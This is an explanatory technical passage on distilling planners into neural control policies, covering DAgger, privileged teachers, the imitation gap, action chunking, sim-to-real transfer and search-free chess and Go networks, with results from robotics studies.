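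The model predictive control (MPC) planner used equations for the arm and controlled it well, but it was too slow. It was therefore distilled into a faster student controller, starting with 3,200 successful planner runs for the two-segment arm. In each DAgger round, the student made 1,000 attempts, and the planner labelled every state the student reached, including those just before a collision.

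Samuel and Verma first had to make one correction to the labels. The arm can reach most goals in several postures, and the planner aimed for a particular one that the student couldn't see. Two runs to the same goal might therefore pair identical inputs with opposite commands, much like the clockwise and anticlockwise swings of the Furuta pendulum. A fixed rule that chose one posture for each goal removed the conflict.

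| Controller | Two segments: goals reached | Two segments: collisions | Three segments: goals reached | Three segments: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free RL | 46.8% | 1.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Behaviour cloning | 55.4% | 16.0% | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| Final DAgger student | 93.7% | 0% | 94.2% | 0% |
| MPC teacher | 95.0% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

The behaviour-cloning row clearly shows compounding error. On planner states held back from training, the two-segment student's commands were off by only 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. It still crashed in 16% of attempts because the runs it learned from, in which the planner never crashed, contained no states close to a collision. One round of DAgger raised success to 90.3% and cut collisions to 0.6%, and a second round eliminated them. On the same goals, the student's success rate was 92.4% and the planner's was 95.0%.

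The student took 0.18 milliseconds per decision with two segments and 0.32 with three, on one thread of a desktop processor. The planner took 68 and 170 times as long, which implies roughly 12 and 54 milliseconds. Only the student was fast enough for the 5-millisecond control step.

The three-segment arm took much more work. The planner reached only 45% of goals at first, because at higher pressures its corrections set the springy bellows oscillating. Choosing postures that the arm could hold at low pressure fixed this, but the new postures folded the arm tightly for nearby goals and were hard for the student to copy. With ordinary DAgger rounds, the student's success rate stalled at 81%. A better encoding of the joint angles and an extra network layer raised it to 87.8%, and three rounds that concentrated on the goals where the student was failing raised it to 94.2%. A further round with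 an even narrower focus lowered it by 9 percentage points.

By this stage the errors were no longer compounding. Most failed attempts ended within 3 cm of the goal, and the student's commands differed from the planner's about twice as much during failed attempts as during successful ones. Samuel and Verma infer that the network fit the regions those failed attempts passed through poorly, because if the student had been drifting, its commands would have differed only slightly from the planner's while its position error grew.

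Training error was a poor predictor of success throughout. On an earlier version of the three-segment task, a wider network raised success from about 64% to 78.8% while the error on held-out data barely changed. Trying to improve the final student with RL raised its reward but lowered its success rate to about 15%, because hovering near the goal earned almost as much reward as settling there.

DAgger prepares a student for states that its own mistakes produce, but not for a change in the robot. With an unexpected load of 0.1 kg on the three-segment arm, the planner still reached every goal, but the student reached only 42.4%. With 0.25 kg, the planner's success rate also fell, to 5.3%. The simulator used the same equations as the planner, so the high success rates don't reflect any loss from moving to hardware.

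### Keeping a bad student away from the controls

DAgger has to let a half-trained student drive. In a simulator a crash costs nothing, but a real drone may not survive the first round. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, kept the MPC teacher in control throughout training and drew it towards the student's behaviour instead. At each step the teacher solves

$$\min_{\pi} \; J_t(\pi \mid x_t) + \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(u \mid x_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(u \mid o_t)\big).$$

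The first term is the expected cost of the rest of the flight. The second measures how far the teacher's action differs from what the student $\pi_\theta$ would do given its sensor readings $o_t$. The drone carries out the action that best balances the two terms. The teacher then solves the problem again without the second term, and the student is trained to match that solution. The drone therefore visits states similar to those the student would reach, but the student learns the best action for each one. If the student would steer into a tree, the cost of a crash outweighs the penalty for differing from the student, so the teacher steers away.

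The method reduces to behaviour cloning when the weight $\lambda$ is near zero and acts much like DAgger when $\lambda$ is very large. Kahn and colleagues found that a broad range of values in between worked. They also proved a bound that grows linearly with task length, though it depends on the square root of the training error, which shrinks more slowly than the error itself.

The PLATO paper tested its method on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, flying through a winding canyon and a forest. The student had either 30 laser distance readings or a camera image of 5 by 20 pixels, while the teacher had the drone's exact state. PLATO averaged less than one crash per training round, about the same as when the planner flew alone. DAgger crashed often once the student did more of the flying. Some versions of DAgger eventually produced policies that flew as long without crashing,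 but they took more rounds. The difference was largest when training moved from the canyon to the forest halfway through, because DAgger then gave control to a student that had never encountered trees. Avoiding crashes during training matters when part of it has to take place on the real machine, but matters little when the planner is distilled entirely in simulation.

### When actions are continuous

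Both of Ross and colleagues' bounds count any difference between the student's action and the teacher's as a mistake. That makes sense for video game buttons, but motor commands are real numbers, so an output of 2.001 counts as a mistake if the planner chose 2.000. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a student's average error can shrink towards zero with more data even though the student almost never matches the teacher exactly. In that case $\varepsilon$ is 1 and neither bound is useful. A useful bound for motor commands has to account for how quickly a small deviation grows.

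Control theorists answer it with a stability condition. Run the same machine twice, from slightly different starting states and with slightly different commands. The machine is exponentially stable if the gap between the runs always satisfies

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|, \qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

The effect of every disturbance shrinks by a factor $\rho$ at each step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small copying errors can still do harm on such a machine. They construct problems in which the machine is stable both by itself and under the teacher's control, yet the student's cost grows at least in proportion to $1.05^T$ until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that multiplies an error by about 130.

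The proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two state variables, and only the second moves in the runs that matter. To copy the teacher, the student must respond to the second variable as the teacher does. In the first machine, this response cancels the link between the variables that had kept the first variable steady. The student must then choose a correction $a$ for the first variable without any examples to learn from. For one setting of the constants, each step multiplies a deviation by $1.5 + a$ in the first machine and by $-0.875 + a$ in the second. Any correction that stabilizes one machine makes the other unstable. The best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, leaves deviations growing by 19% a step in both, so an error of 1 mm would exceed 10 cm after 27 steps.

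This result applies to students whose output varies smoothly with the current state and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on that state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from the teacher's recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

The result concerns learning "from recordings alone", which limits what it means for premise 2. In the construction, the learner doesn't know how the machine works and can't query the teacher further. An engineer who distils a planner already has a model of the machine, and can run the student on it, see the first variable drift, and query the planner for the missing correction. The theory is therefore a stronger argument against cloning recorded human demonstrations than against distilling a planner with DAgger, as long as the model is close enough to the real machine.

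### Noise and action chunks

Some remedies don't require querying the teacher again. Simchowitz and colleagues show that behaviour cloning works, even on unstable machines, if the teacher's runs are spread widely enough around its usual path and the teacher can recover from disturbances. The simplest way to spread the runs is to add noise. The teacher picks a command, the robot carries out a randomly altered version, and the training data record the original command. The student therefore trains on examples of the robot pushed off course, paired with the right response.

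In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why plain random noise is enough. The student's mistakes and the noise both reach the machine through its motors, so the noise spreads the examples furthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest. Under their assumptions, the error over a run grows only in proportion to task length. They recommend mixing noisy runs with clean ones, because noise alone shifts the examples away from the path the student should follow. On two simulated walking and running bodies, this mix, collected entirely before training, did about as well as DAgger. When they recorded the altered commands as labels instead of the unaltered ones, the student failed badly.

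Zhang and colleagues' proof requires a teacher that recovers from disturbances and whose commands vary smoothly with the state. They acknowledge that MPC doesn't always meet the second condition. Its rule for mapping states to commands has kinks where a constraint takes effect, and jumps in tasks like the Furuta swing-up. They expect the result to extend to rules made of smooth pieces but haven't proved it.

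Another remedy is to use action chunks, in which the robot carries out several commands without reading its state again. Many VLAs use them partly to cover a slow network's delay, which is the usual justification, but Zhang and colleagues show that chunks can also stop errors from compounding. Each time the network reads the state, it can turn a small deviation into a bad command. During a chunk it doesn't read the state, and on a stable machine the deviation fades. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each prediction can triple a deviation and the machine then shrinks it by 10% per step. A chunk of 11 steps leaves $3 \times 0.9^{11} \approx 0.94$ of the original deviation, so errors shrink from one chunk to the next. With a new prediction at every step, they could grow by a factor of 2.7 each time.

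The robot gets this protection only if it carries out the whole chunk, not if it predicts many actions and uses only the first. In a simulated task where an arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. Short chunks are enough according to the theory. Longer ones add little benefit and delay the robot's reaction to surprises.

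The machine must also be stable without corrections from the network. Many robot arms are, because the network only sets the gripper's target position and a fast conventional controller holds the gripper there, so deviations fade even while the network is idle. A balancing pole has no such controller, and neither does a legged body whose network commands the joints directly. When Zhang and colleagues used chunks on a simulated running figure of that kind, performance collapsed.

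## Teachers that know more than the robot can sense

DAgger can give the student a correct action for every state it reaches, but the student may lack the information needed to choose that action itself. Premise 3 is that a policy can learn from a teacher with privileged information, such as a plate's exact position, and still control a real robot using only the robot's own sensors.

Engineers usually train in two stages. They first build a teacher that receives the simulator's full state $s_t$, either by writing a planner or by training a policy with RL. They then train a student to produce the same commands from sensor readings $o_t$, often with a short record of past readings:

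$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\| \pi_\theta(o_{t-k},\dots,o_t) - \pi^*(s_t) \right\|^2\,\right].$$

The robot carries only the student. Levine and colleagues' bottle-capping policy and the PLATO drone both had teachers of this kind.

Training is easier when the teacher gets exact information about the robot's surroundings and the student learns to copy it from sensor data. A planner needs a state to search from, and an RL teacher learns faster when it doesn't also have to work out what is around it. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on a simulated four-legged robot. A network that learned by RL directly from the robot's sensors could neither walk on a slope nor climb a step. The same network learned to do both by copying a teacher that had exact data on the terrain.

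### Why a student may never learn to look

Suppose a mug stands behind one of two boxes, with equal probability, and the camera on the robot's arm can't see behind either. Raising the arm for a second would show where the mug is. The teacher already has the mug's position, so it reaches left (command $-1$) or right (command $+1$) at once. The student receives the same image in both cases and has to choose one command $u$ for both. Its average squared error is

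$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u-1)^2 = u^2 + 1,$$

which is smallest at $u = 0$, so the arm moves straight ahead between the boxes. A student that outputs probabilities would pick a side at random instead. More examples don't help, because without the missing information the error can't fall below 1.

The student also never learns to raise the arm to look, because the teacher never needs to. DAgger doesn't change this, since the teacher's label for the starting position is still "left" or "right". If a reach takes four seconds and a wrong guess adds eight, guessing takes eight seconds on average and looking first takes five, so looking first is the student's best behaviour.

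Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that this happens in general. With enough data and a flexible enough network, a student that learns to match the teacher's action probabilities ends up with

$$\pi(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^*(s) \mid o\right],$$

the teacher's behaviour averaged over every situation that looks the same to the student. They call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. In one of their examples, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and the teacher always walks straight to it. The student moves left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is ten steps away and the robot can see one step ahead, this takes 91 steps on average. Walking to one end, and turning back if the goal isn't there, takes 19.

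Since the gap comes from a difference in information, one remedy is to give the teacher less information. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closer to their own. *IGDrivSim* (2024) reports a similar result in a maze. A student with a limited view that copied an expert with a full view never learned to explore, but it quickly learned the best policy when both had the same view. However, a restricted teacher is harder to build. A planner that doesn't know the mug's position has to consider what it might see after raising the arm, which makes its search much larger.

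### Memory in place of sight

The robot's ordinary movements often reveal the missing information, so it doesn't need to search for it. Lee and colleagues relied on this to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot, without cameras.

Their teacher was an RL policy. Its privileged inputs included the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside push. The student had only the robot's sense of its own body: joint positions and speeds, and readings of its tilt and motion. It received these as a record covering the last two seconds, in steps of 20 milliseconds. Training penalised two differences from the teacher:

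$$\mathcal{L} = (\bar{a}_t - a_t)^2 + (\bar{l}_t - l_t)^2 .$$

The first term compares the commands $\bar a_t$ and $a_t$. The second compares $\bar{l}_t$, a short list of numbers into which the teacher's network compresses its privileged information, with $l_t$, the student's attempt to recover that list from its record. The student therefore had to infer the terrain as well as copy the movement. It trained on states it reached itself, as in DAgger.

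When a front foot hit a 16.8 cm step that the robot couldn't see, the leg's motion stopped early. The collision stayed in the record, and on the next swing the robot lifted the foot as high as 22.5 cm, compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground, a reflex nobody had programmed. Lee and colleagues also trained a separate network that could reconstruct the approximate shape of the ground near the foot from the student's internal values. This is good evidence that the student had learned to infer some of the information given to the teacher.

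The researchers varied the record's length to test the role of memory. Length made little difference on smooth slopes, but students with longer records climbed higher steps, especially with their hind legs, which they could control using what had happened to the front legs. Under a steady sideways push of 50 newtons, a student with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less than one with a single reading.

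The trained controller went straight from simulation to two generations of the physical robot. With it, the robots walked through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation, none of which the simulator contained. In an underground robotics competition, it controlled two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure. It also enabled a robot to climb steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying 10 kg, nearly a quarter of the robot's weight, although training had never included that load.

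The teacher was not a planner, so the study is evidence for premise 3 but not for premise 1. Even with memory, the robot must touch something before it can respond to it. Lee and colleagues note that the robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

### Planners that taught cars and drones

Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, used distillation to replace expensive sensors. Their robot was a one-fifth-scale car on an oval dirt track. The teacher was an MPC planner that looked two seconds ahead and located the car with satellite positioning and motion sensors costing over $6,000. The student had one camera and wheel-speed sensors, which together cost less than $500. It sent steering and throttle commands 50 times a second. The wheel-speed sensors mattered because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is going.

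After three rounds of DAgger on the real car, with 12,000 examples (four minutes of driving), the student averaged 6.07 metres per second against the planner's 6.05 and completed all three of its one-minute tests. A student that cloned the same number of examples from the planner's own driving lasted 69% of the minute on average. The planner already ran in real time on the car, so the student's advantage was that it needed less computing and cheaper hardware. Training on the real car avoided a sim-to-real gap, but the tests covered only one track.

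In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) trained a drone controller entirely in simulation. The drone had to fly loops and rolls with accelerations of up to 3g, at which camera images blur and position estimates drift. An MPC teacher with access to the drone's exact state followed a precomputed path for each manoeuvre. The student received the same path and the last few camera and motion readings, and it learned from 150 simulated flights.

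In the most informative comparison, the same kind of planner had only the student's inputs, so it had to estimate the drone's state from the camera and motion sensors. On a long sequence of manoeuvres, the planner completed 70% of simulated flights and the student 95%. On a single loop, the planner was off by 43 cm on average and the student by 24 cm. A student can therefore do worse than its privileged teacher and still beat a planner limited to the robot's own sensors, which makes premise 3 easier to satisfy than a comparison with the teacher suggests. On the physical drone, the student completed all ten attempts at each of three manoeuvres, but it flew in open air and followed a path that engineers had supplied.

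*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) trained a drone to avoid obstacles. The teacher had an exact three-dimensional map and unlimited time to sample many collision-free paths. The student had a depth image, which records the distance to each visible point, along with motion readings and a rough route that ran through obstacles.

Two design choices dealt with averaging. The teacher planned only a short way ahead, so its choices depended mostly on things the student could also detect. With a longer plan, it might have swerved early to avoid a wall hidden behind a tree, which the student could not have detected. The student also proposed several paths at once and estimated how good each one was. Training matched these proposals to different good paths from the teacher, so one could pass to the left of a tree and another to the right, instead of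 both being averaged into a single path that hit the trunk.

The student had trained only among simulated trees and simple shapes. In real forests and on snowy slopes, it never crashed at average speeds of 3 and 5 metres per second. It succeeded in 8 of 10 flights at 7 metres per second and in 60% of flights at 10 metres per second. The best earlier systems with similar equipment had averaged at most 2.29 metres per second in comparable places. The two crashes at 7 metres per second happened when the drone was turning quickly and an obstacle came into view too late. A policy using that camera could have avoided them only by flying more cautiously. At 10 metres per second, air resistance, falling battery power and blurred images also widened the gap between the simulator and the real drone.

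### Adding reinforcement learning

Memory doesn't help a robot that has to go and look for the information it's missing. RL can reward looking, because it scores the result rather than whether the robot did what the teacher would have done. *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021) shows how much RL can add to a distilled policy, using a simulated robot arm that works around obstacles.

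The teacher was an RL policy that called a motion planner for large movements, so that the arm would reach around obstacles without hitting them. The teacher had the exact positions of all objects, while the student received images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The student first cloned the teacher, which was nearly enough for pushing a cube (99.4% success) and fitting a table leg (97%). For lifting a can out of a box, the teacher succeeded in 95% of attempts and the student in 62%.

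Further training with RL raised the student's success rate at lifting to 99% and cut the average attempt from 109 steps to 42, partly because the student no longer copied the planner's jerky detours. During this stage a second network, the critic, estimated how well each attempt was going. It could use exact positions because the critic is needed only in training. Without a cloned policy to start from, RL from images solved none of the three tasks. Cloning provided a policy that sometimes succeeded, which RL could then improve beyond the teacher.

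Starting with imitation can also make RL harder. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 and opens with a fixed code, which the student can find only by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher can tell which is which. The teacher always opens the best door. A student that copies it picks one of the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3. It has also learned to ignore the first door, so it is less likely to discover the code than a student that never imitated the teacher.

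Their remedy decides between the two methods in each situation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, w(s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + (1-w(s))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} \right].$$

A helper network predicts the teacher's action from the student's inputs. The weight $w$ is near 1 where the prediction is accurate, so the student imitates, and near 0 where it isn't, so the student learns from reward. For the mug, the helper can't predict the first move, so the student can learn from reward to raise its arm. Once the mug is in view, the student imitates the teacher. Across thirteen simulated tasks, this generally did better than imitation, RL or fixed mixtures of the two. All such methods need a reward for the student to learn from. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead proposes combining the expert's examples with the engineer's advance estimate of how heavily exploration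 is likely to be penalized.

*TADPO* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined a planner, a privileged teacher and RL to drive a full-sized vehicle off-road. A coarse map supplied waypoints 80 metres apart, and ditches or rocks might lie in the way. In simulation, a sampling planner filled in a safe path with a point every 6 metres, and an RL teacher learned to follow it. The student had only images and the distant waypoints, so it had to learn to find its own way from one waypoint to the next.

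About half of the student's updates were ordinary RL on its own driving. The other half used recordings of the teacher and increased

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \min(\rho,\, 1.5)\,\hat{\Delta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is how much better the teacher did from a given point than the student is predicted to do, and $\rho$ is the student's probability of choosing the teacher's action divided by the teacher's own. An example has no effect on the student if the teacher did no better, and it stops having an effect once the student is 1.5 times as likely as the teacher to choose the action.

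| Controller in simulation | Time per decision | Steep slopes | Obstacles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and teacher, with the simulator paused | 2.02 s | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Sampling planner cut down for real-time use | 0.12 s | 38% | 25% | 27% |
| Student trained with DAgger | 0.002 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Student trained with TADPO | 0.002 s | 75% | 85% | 67% |

The percentages are success rates on 8, 8 and 15 test routes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences between the controllers are large. The student was a thousand times faster than the full planner and did far better than the version of the planner that could run in real time. DAgger and RL alone both scored zero. Wu and colleagues attribute DAgger's failure to compounding errors. The imitation gap seems at least as likely a cause, because DAgger trains on the student's own states, which should limit compounding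 errors, while the teacher was following a detailed path that the student couldn't see.

They then trained a version for a real two-tonne vehicle, using waypoints 20 metres apart and only a forward-facing camera. Without any practice on the vehicle, it completed an 800-metre course at an average speed of 3.4 metres per second, with an average deviation of about half a metre from the intended path. Avoiding traffic barrels was harder, and in 12 runs on a 120-metre stretch it covered an average of 71% of the distance.

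### From simulation to hardware

A student that works from simulated sensors may still fail on real ones. Kaufmann and colleagues derived a bound on how much performance it can lose this way, leaving aside differences in the motors:

$$J(\pi_{\text{real}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sim}}) \le C K \, \mathbb{E}\left[D_W(M, L)\right].$$

$J$ is the total cost of a flight. $D_W(M, L)$ measures how far real sensor readings $M$ differ from simulated readings $L$ in the same state. $K$ is how sharply the policy's commands change with its inputs, and $C$ is how much a change in command can affect the cost. The bound suggests choosing inputs that look alike in simulation and reality, even if that means discarding information.

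Kaufmann and colleagues gave their student the movements of a few dozen distinctive points in the image instead of the image itself. These movements depend on how the drone and the scene are arranged, and hardly at all on colour or lighting. With new background pictures in the simulator, a student that used the points completed every flight. A student that used raw images completed none, though it had completed 80% with the backgrounds it trained on. Loquercio and colleagues used depth images for the same purpose, since the standard method for computing them makes similar errors on real and simulated scenes. For their real vehicle, Wu and colleagues passed the camera images through a large vision network already trained on real photographs.

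No choice of inputs can correct a wrong value for friction, so engineers vary the simulator's physical constants from run to run, a method known as domain randomisation. The student then has to cope with a range of possible robots, which ideally includes the real one. Kaufmann and colleagues varied the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio and the constant errors in its motion sensors by up to 10%. Lee and colleagues varied friction, added noise and pushed the robot. They also replaced the textbook equations for the motors with a network that had learned how the real motors respond.

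Randomising the physics creates its own imitation gap. If the teacher receives the friction value and walks differently on ice and on gravel, a student without memory learns an average of the two gaits. With a record of recent slips, the student can estimate the friction and choose the right gait, so randomised physics and memory work best together. *PA-LOCO* (2024) describes a related method for legged robots, RMA, that adapts to new conditions within fractions of a second. The network adapts by responding to its latest readings, without changing its weights while the robot walks, and it can only handle variations similar to those in training. Without such preparation, a robot can struggle, as Samuel and Verma's pneumatic arm did with an unexpected load.

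### Pushing, hooking and soft objects

The evidence for premise 3 is strong for driving, walking and flying, where the robot mainly has to control its own body. It is much weaker for handling objects without a firm grip. Shcherba and Toussaint, in *Policy Distillation from a Model-Based Expert for Non-Prehensile Manipulation*, tested two such tasks at the Technical University of Berlin. In one, a robot arm slides a cylinder across a table to a target, and in the other, it uses a hook to pull a block off a shelf.

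Shcherba and Toussaint's planner used exact positions and shapes to produce 1,000 example motions in simulation, while the students learned from images and joint readings. The best students succeeded in 88% of simulated pushes and 92.6% of simulated shelf retrievals. Students trained only in simulation did not transfer to the real arm, even with randomised images, because the tasks needed more geometric precision than they had learned in simulation. Shcherba and Toussaint therefore ran the planner on the real arm and trained new students on about 250 examples collected there. In 50 trials of each task, these students succeeded in 68% of pushes and 40% of retrievals. The push rate was 20 percentage points lower than in simulation and the retrieval rate was less than half the simulated rate, although the paper describes the results as comparable.

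These students learned from real images, so a difference between real and simulated pictures can't explain the remaining failures. The small number of examples may explain some of them. Shcherba and Toussaint also point out that their planner never demonstrates a recovery, so a student that nudges the cylinder off course has no example to follow. DAgger or added noise might help. An engineer also had to write the planner's constraints and cost functions by hand for each task, and would have to do so again for new shapes, which is a harder problem for the larger argument.

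Contact is hard to simulate for legs too. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2020 that simulators were severely limited in modeling slipping, soft contact and crumbling ground, yet their robot handled all three after training on rigid terrain. A walking robot can tolerate an inaccurate model because it takes a new step in less than a second, and the exact spot where the last foot landed doesn't matter as long as the body stays up. But a robot that pushes a cylinder has to get the cylinder to the right place. How far the cylinder slides and turns depends on the friction underneath it, which the camera can't measure and which may vary across the table.

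Soft objects make the task harder for both the teacher and the student. Six numbers describe a rigid plate's position and orientation, but a wet cloth can fold in countless ways, and some of the folds are hidden from the camera. The teacher needs a simulator that predicts how the cloth will stretch and stick, and the student has to infer the cloth's shape from the visible part. A sense of touch would provide some of the missing information, as joint readings did for the walking robot. But to learn from touch in simulation, the student needs realistic touch readings, which depend on the small forces and deformations at the point of contact, where errors in the simulated physics matter most. A gripper needs these details to detect a slipping plate, so the simulation can't leave them out the way the drone's depth images left out the texture of trees.

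## What a policy loses when the search is removed

Premise 4 is that the policy loses little compared with the planner. Even in familiar situations, the policy may choose slightly worse actions because the network imitates the planner imperfectly. In an unfamiliar situation, such as a bottle standing in the tote, it may fail where a planner could still work out a path from its model. And if the goal or the constraints change, for example because the plate now holds soup and must stay level, the policy may need retraining.

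### When a fixed amount of computation is enough

A search uses its computing time on one state. As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out, it can find a strong action for that state but learns nothing that carries over to others. A network does the same small amount of computation for every state and relies on regularities across states. Distillation therefore works best when similar states call for similar actions, or when a short calculation can tell the cases apart. The one-step control problem that two network units solved exactly is an extreme example. Chess is much harder, because a one-square difference in a pawn's position can turn a winning move into a losing one, and often the only way to tell is to work through the replies.

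A deeper network performs more steps in sequence, which might let it carry out something like a short search internally. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared networks of different depths, but with the same number of parameters, on chess puzzles. The network with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, the one with eight solved 79.5% and the one with sixteen solved 81.3%, but the one with thirty-two did no better than the one with eight.

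### Expert iteration

Ordinary distillation leaves the planner unchanged. Expert iteration uses each new policy to improve the planner, then distils the improved planner. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced it for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges with a chain of stones. Their planner was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations and gives more of them to moves that have done well so far. One round works like this:

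1. The current policy $\hat\pi$ plays against itself, and the program collects positions $s$ from those games.
2. The search runs in each position with the policy's help. It adds a bonus to the score of each move $a$,
$$w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1},$$
where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried that move and $w$ is a constant. The bonus directs early simulations towards moves the policy favours, then fades as results accumulate.
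3. A new policy learns to match the share of simulations that each move received, by minimising
$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \hat\pi(a \mid s).$$
4. The new policy replaces the old one inside the search, and the next round begins.

Training on the share of simulations the search gives each move provides the network with more information than training on the chosen move alone. If the search divides its simulations almost evenly between two moves, confusing them does little harm, and the loss on shares penalises the mistake only lightly. A network trained on shares predicted the search's choice about as well as one trained on chosen moves, but it was about 50 Elo points stronger. On the Elo rating scale, a 200-point lead means roughly a 75% chance of winning.

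After training on four batches of 100,000 positions, the Hex network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, which is statistically a tie. The network used a single pass per move, while the search used 10,000 simulations. When Anthony and colleagues put the same network inside the search, the combination won 97% of games against the plain search. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

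The network was thus at least as strong as the first search it learned from, but it also made a much stronger search possible. In each round, the policy can be no stronger than the search it copies, and improving the search raises that limit.

### Board games with the search switched off

AlphaGo Zero applied the same cycle to Go on a much larger scale. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random play and ran 1,600 simulations for each move. Their network learned to output move probabilities $p$ and a prediction $v$ of the winner. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, its training loss was

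$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a ,$$

where $z$ is the actual winner and $\pi$ is the search's distribution over moves. The prediction $v$ let the search judge a position without playing the game to its end. After 40 days and 29 million games, the researchers tested the network alone by having it play its most probable move.

In their chess study, Ruoss and colleagues distilled a fixed teacher, the engine Stockfish 16. They took positions from 10 million human games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would take about 24 years to compute without parallel processing. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict them, and it played whichever move it rated highest. They also tested two programs that learn by self-play, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, with and without search.

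| Program | Network alone (Elo) | With search (Elo) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| Network distilled from Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 (the teacher) | 412 |

Go and chess ratings use different scales, so only the gaps within each game can be compared. With a gap of 412 points, the distilled chess network should score about 9% against its teacher. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, AlphaGo Zero's network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

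Both networks are nevertheless strong players. The chess network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. AlphaGo Zero's network came within 90 rating points of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used a search spread over 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion. A policy can therefore be good enough for a job even when it is far worse than the planner that uses it.

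Enlarging the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters narrowed the chess gap by only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was "still beyond reach". They acknowledge that Leela's developers adapted the design to chess and built networks of similar size that play better with less computation. Search still led in April 2026, when Stockfish and Leela were rated 3,652 and 3,444 on a list for chess programs, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

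The distilled network also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. When several moves led to a win, it gave them nearly the same score. Because it had no record of its earlier moves, it could then switch back and forth between plans. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. An arm that can pass an obstacle on either side could waver in the same way, although carrying out a whole action chunk would commit it to one side for a while.

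The size of the loss in Go is a poor guide to its size in robotics. In board games like Go and chess, the board is fully visible and the search has the exact rules, so looking further ahead nearly always helps. A robot's planner has an imperfect model, and a more thorough search may find plans that exploit the model's errors. In simulated control tasks, *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) found that planning further ahead or refining plans for longer sometimes made performance worse. A robot also has to cope with worn motors, noisy sensors and delays, which a chess program does not. On the other hand, a robot arm can often put a plate down a centimetre off target without harm, whereas a chess opponent punishes small mistakes.

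### Distilled planners in simulated robots

Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2022) reported the most favourable result for premise 4 in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*. They found that they could distil a planner into a policy "without any loss of performance". The planner started its search from actions the policy proposed, and the policy learned from the planner's actions. They tested this on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" with 8 controlled joints and a small humanoid, the OP3, with 20. Each had to walk forwards, walk backwards and move into a series of target poses drawn from thousands.

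Distilling the planner into a policy required both imitation and RL. On the target-pose tasks, a policy trained by RL alone on the planner's data did no better than one trained without a planner, even though the planner itself did well. Adding behaviour cloning closed the gap between the policy and the planner.

The planner was also weak without the policy. On the OP3's target-pose task, a good learned controller scored about 730. A planner that searched from random proposals scored about 11, even with the exact simulator as its model and 2,000 sampled plans per decision. The robot had too many possible movements for the planner to find a useful one by chance. The policy already supplied much of the planner's skill, which is partly why it lost little when the search was removed.

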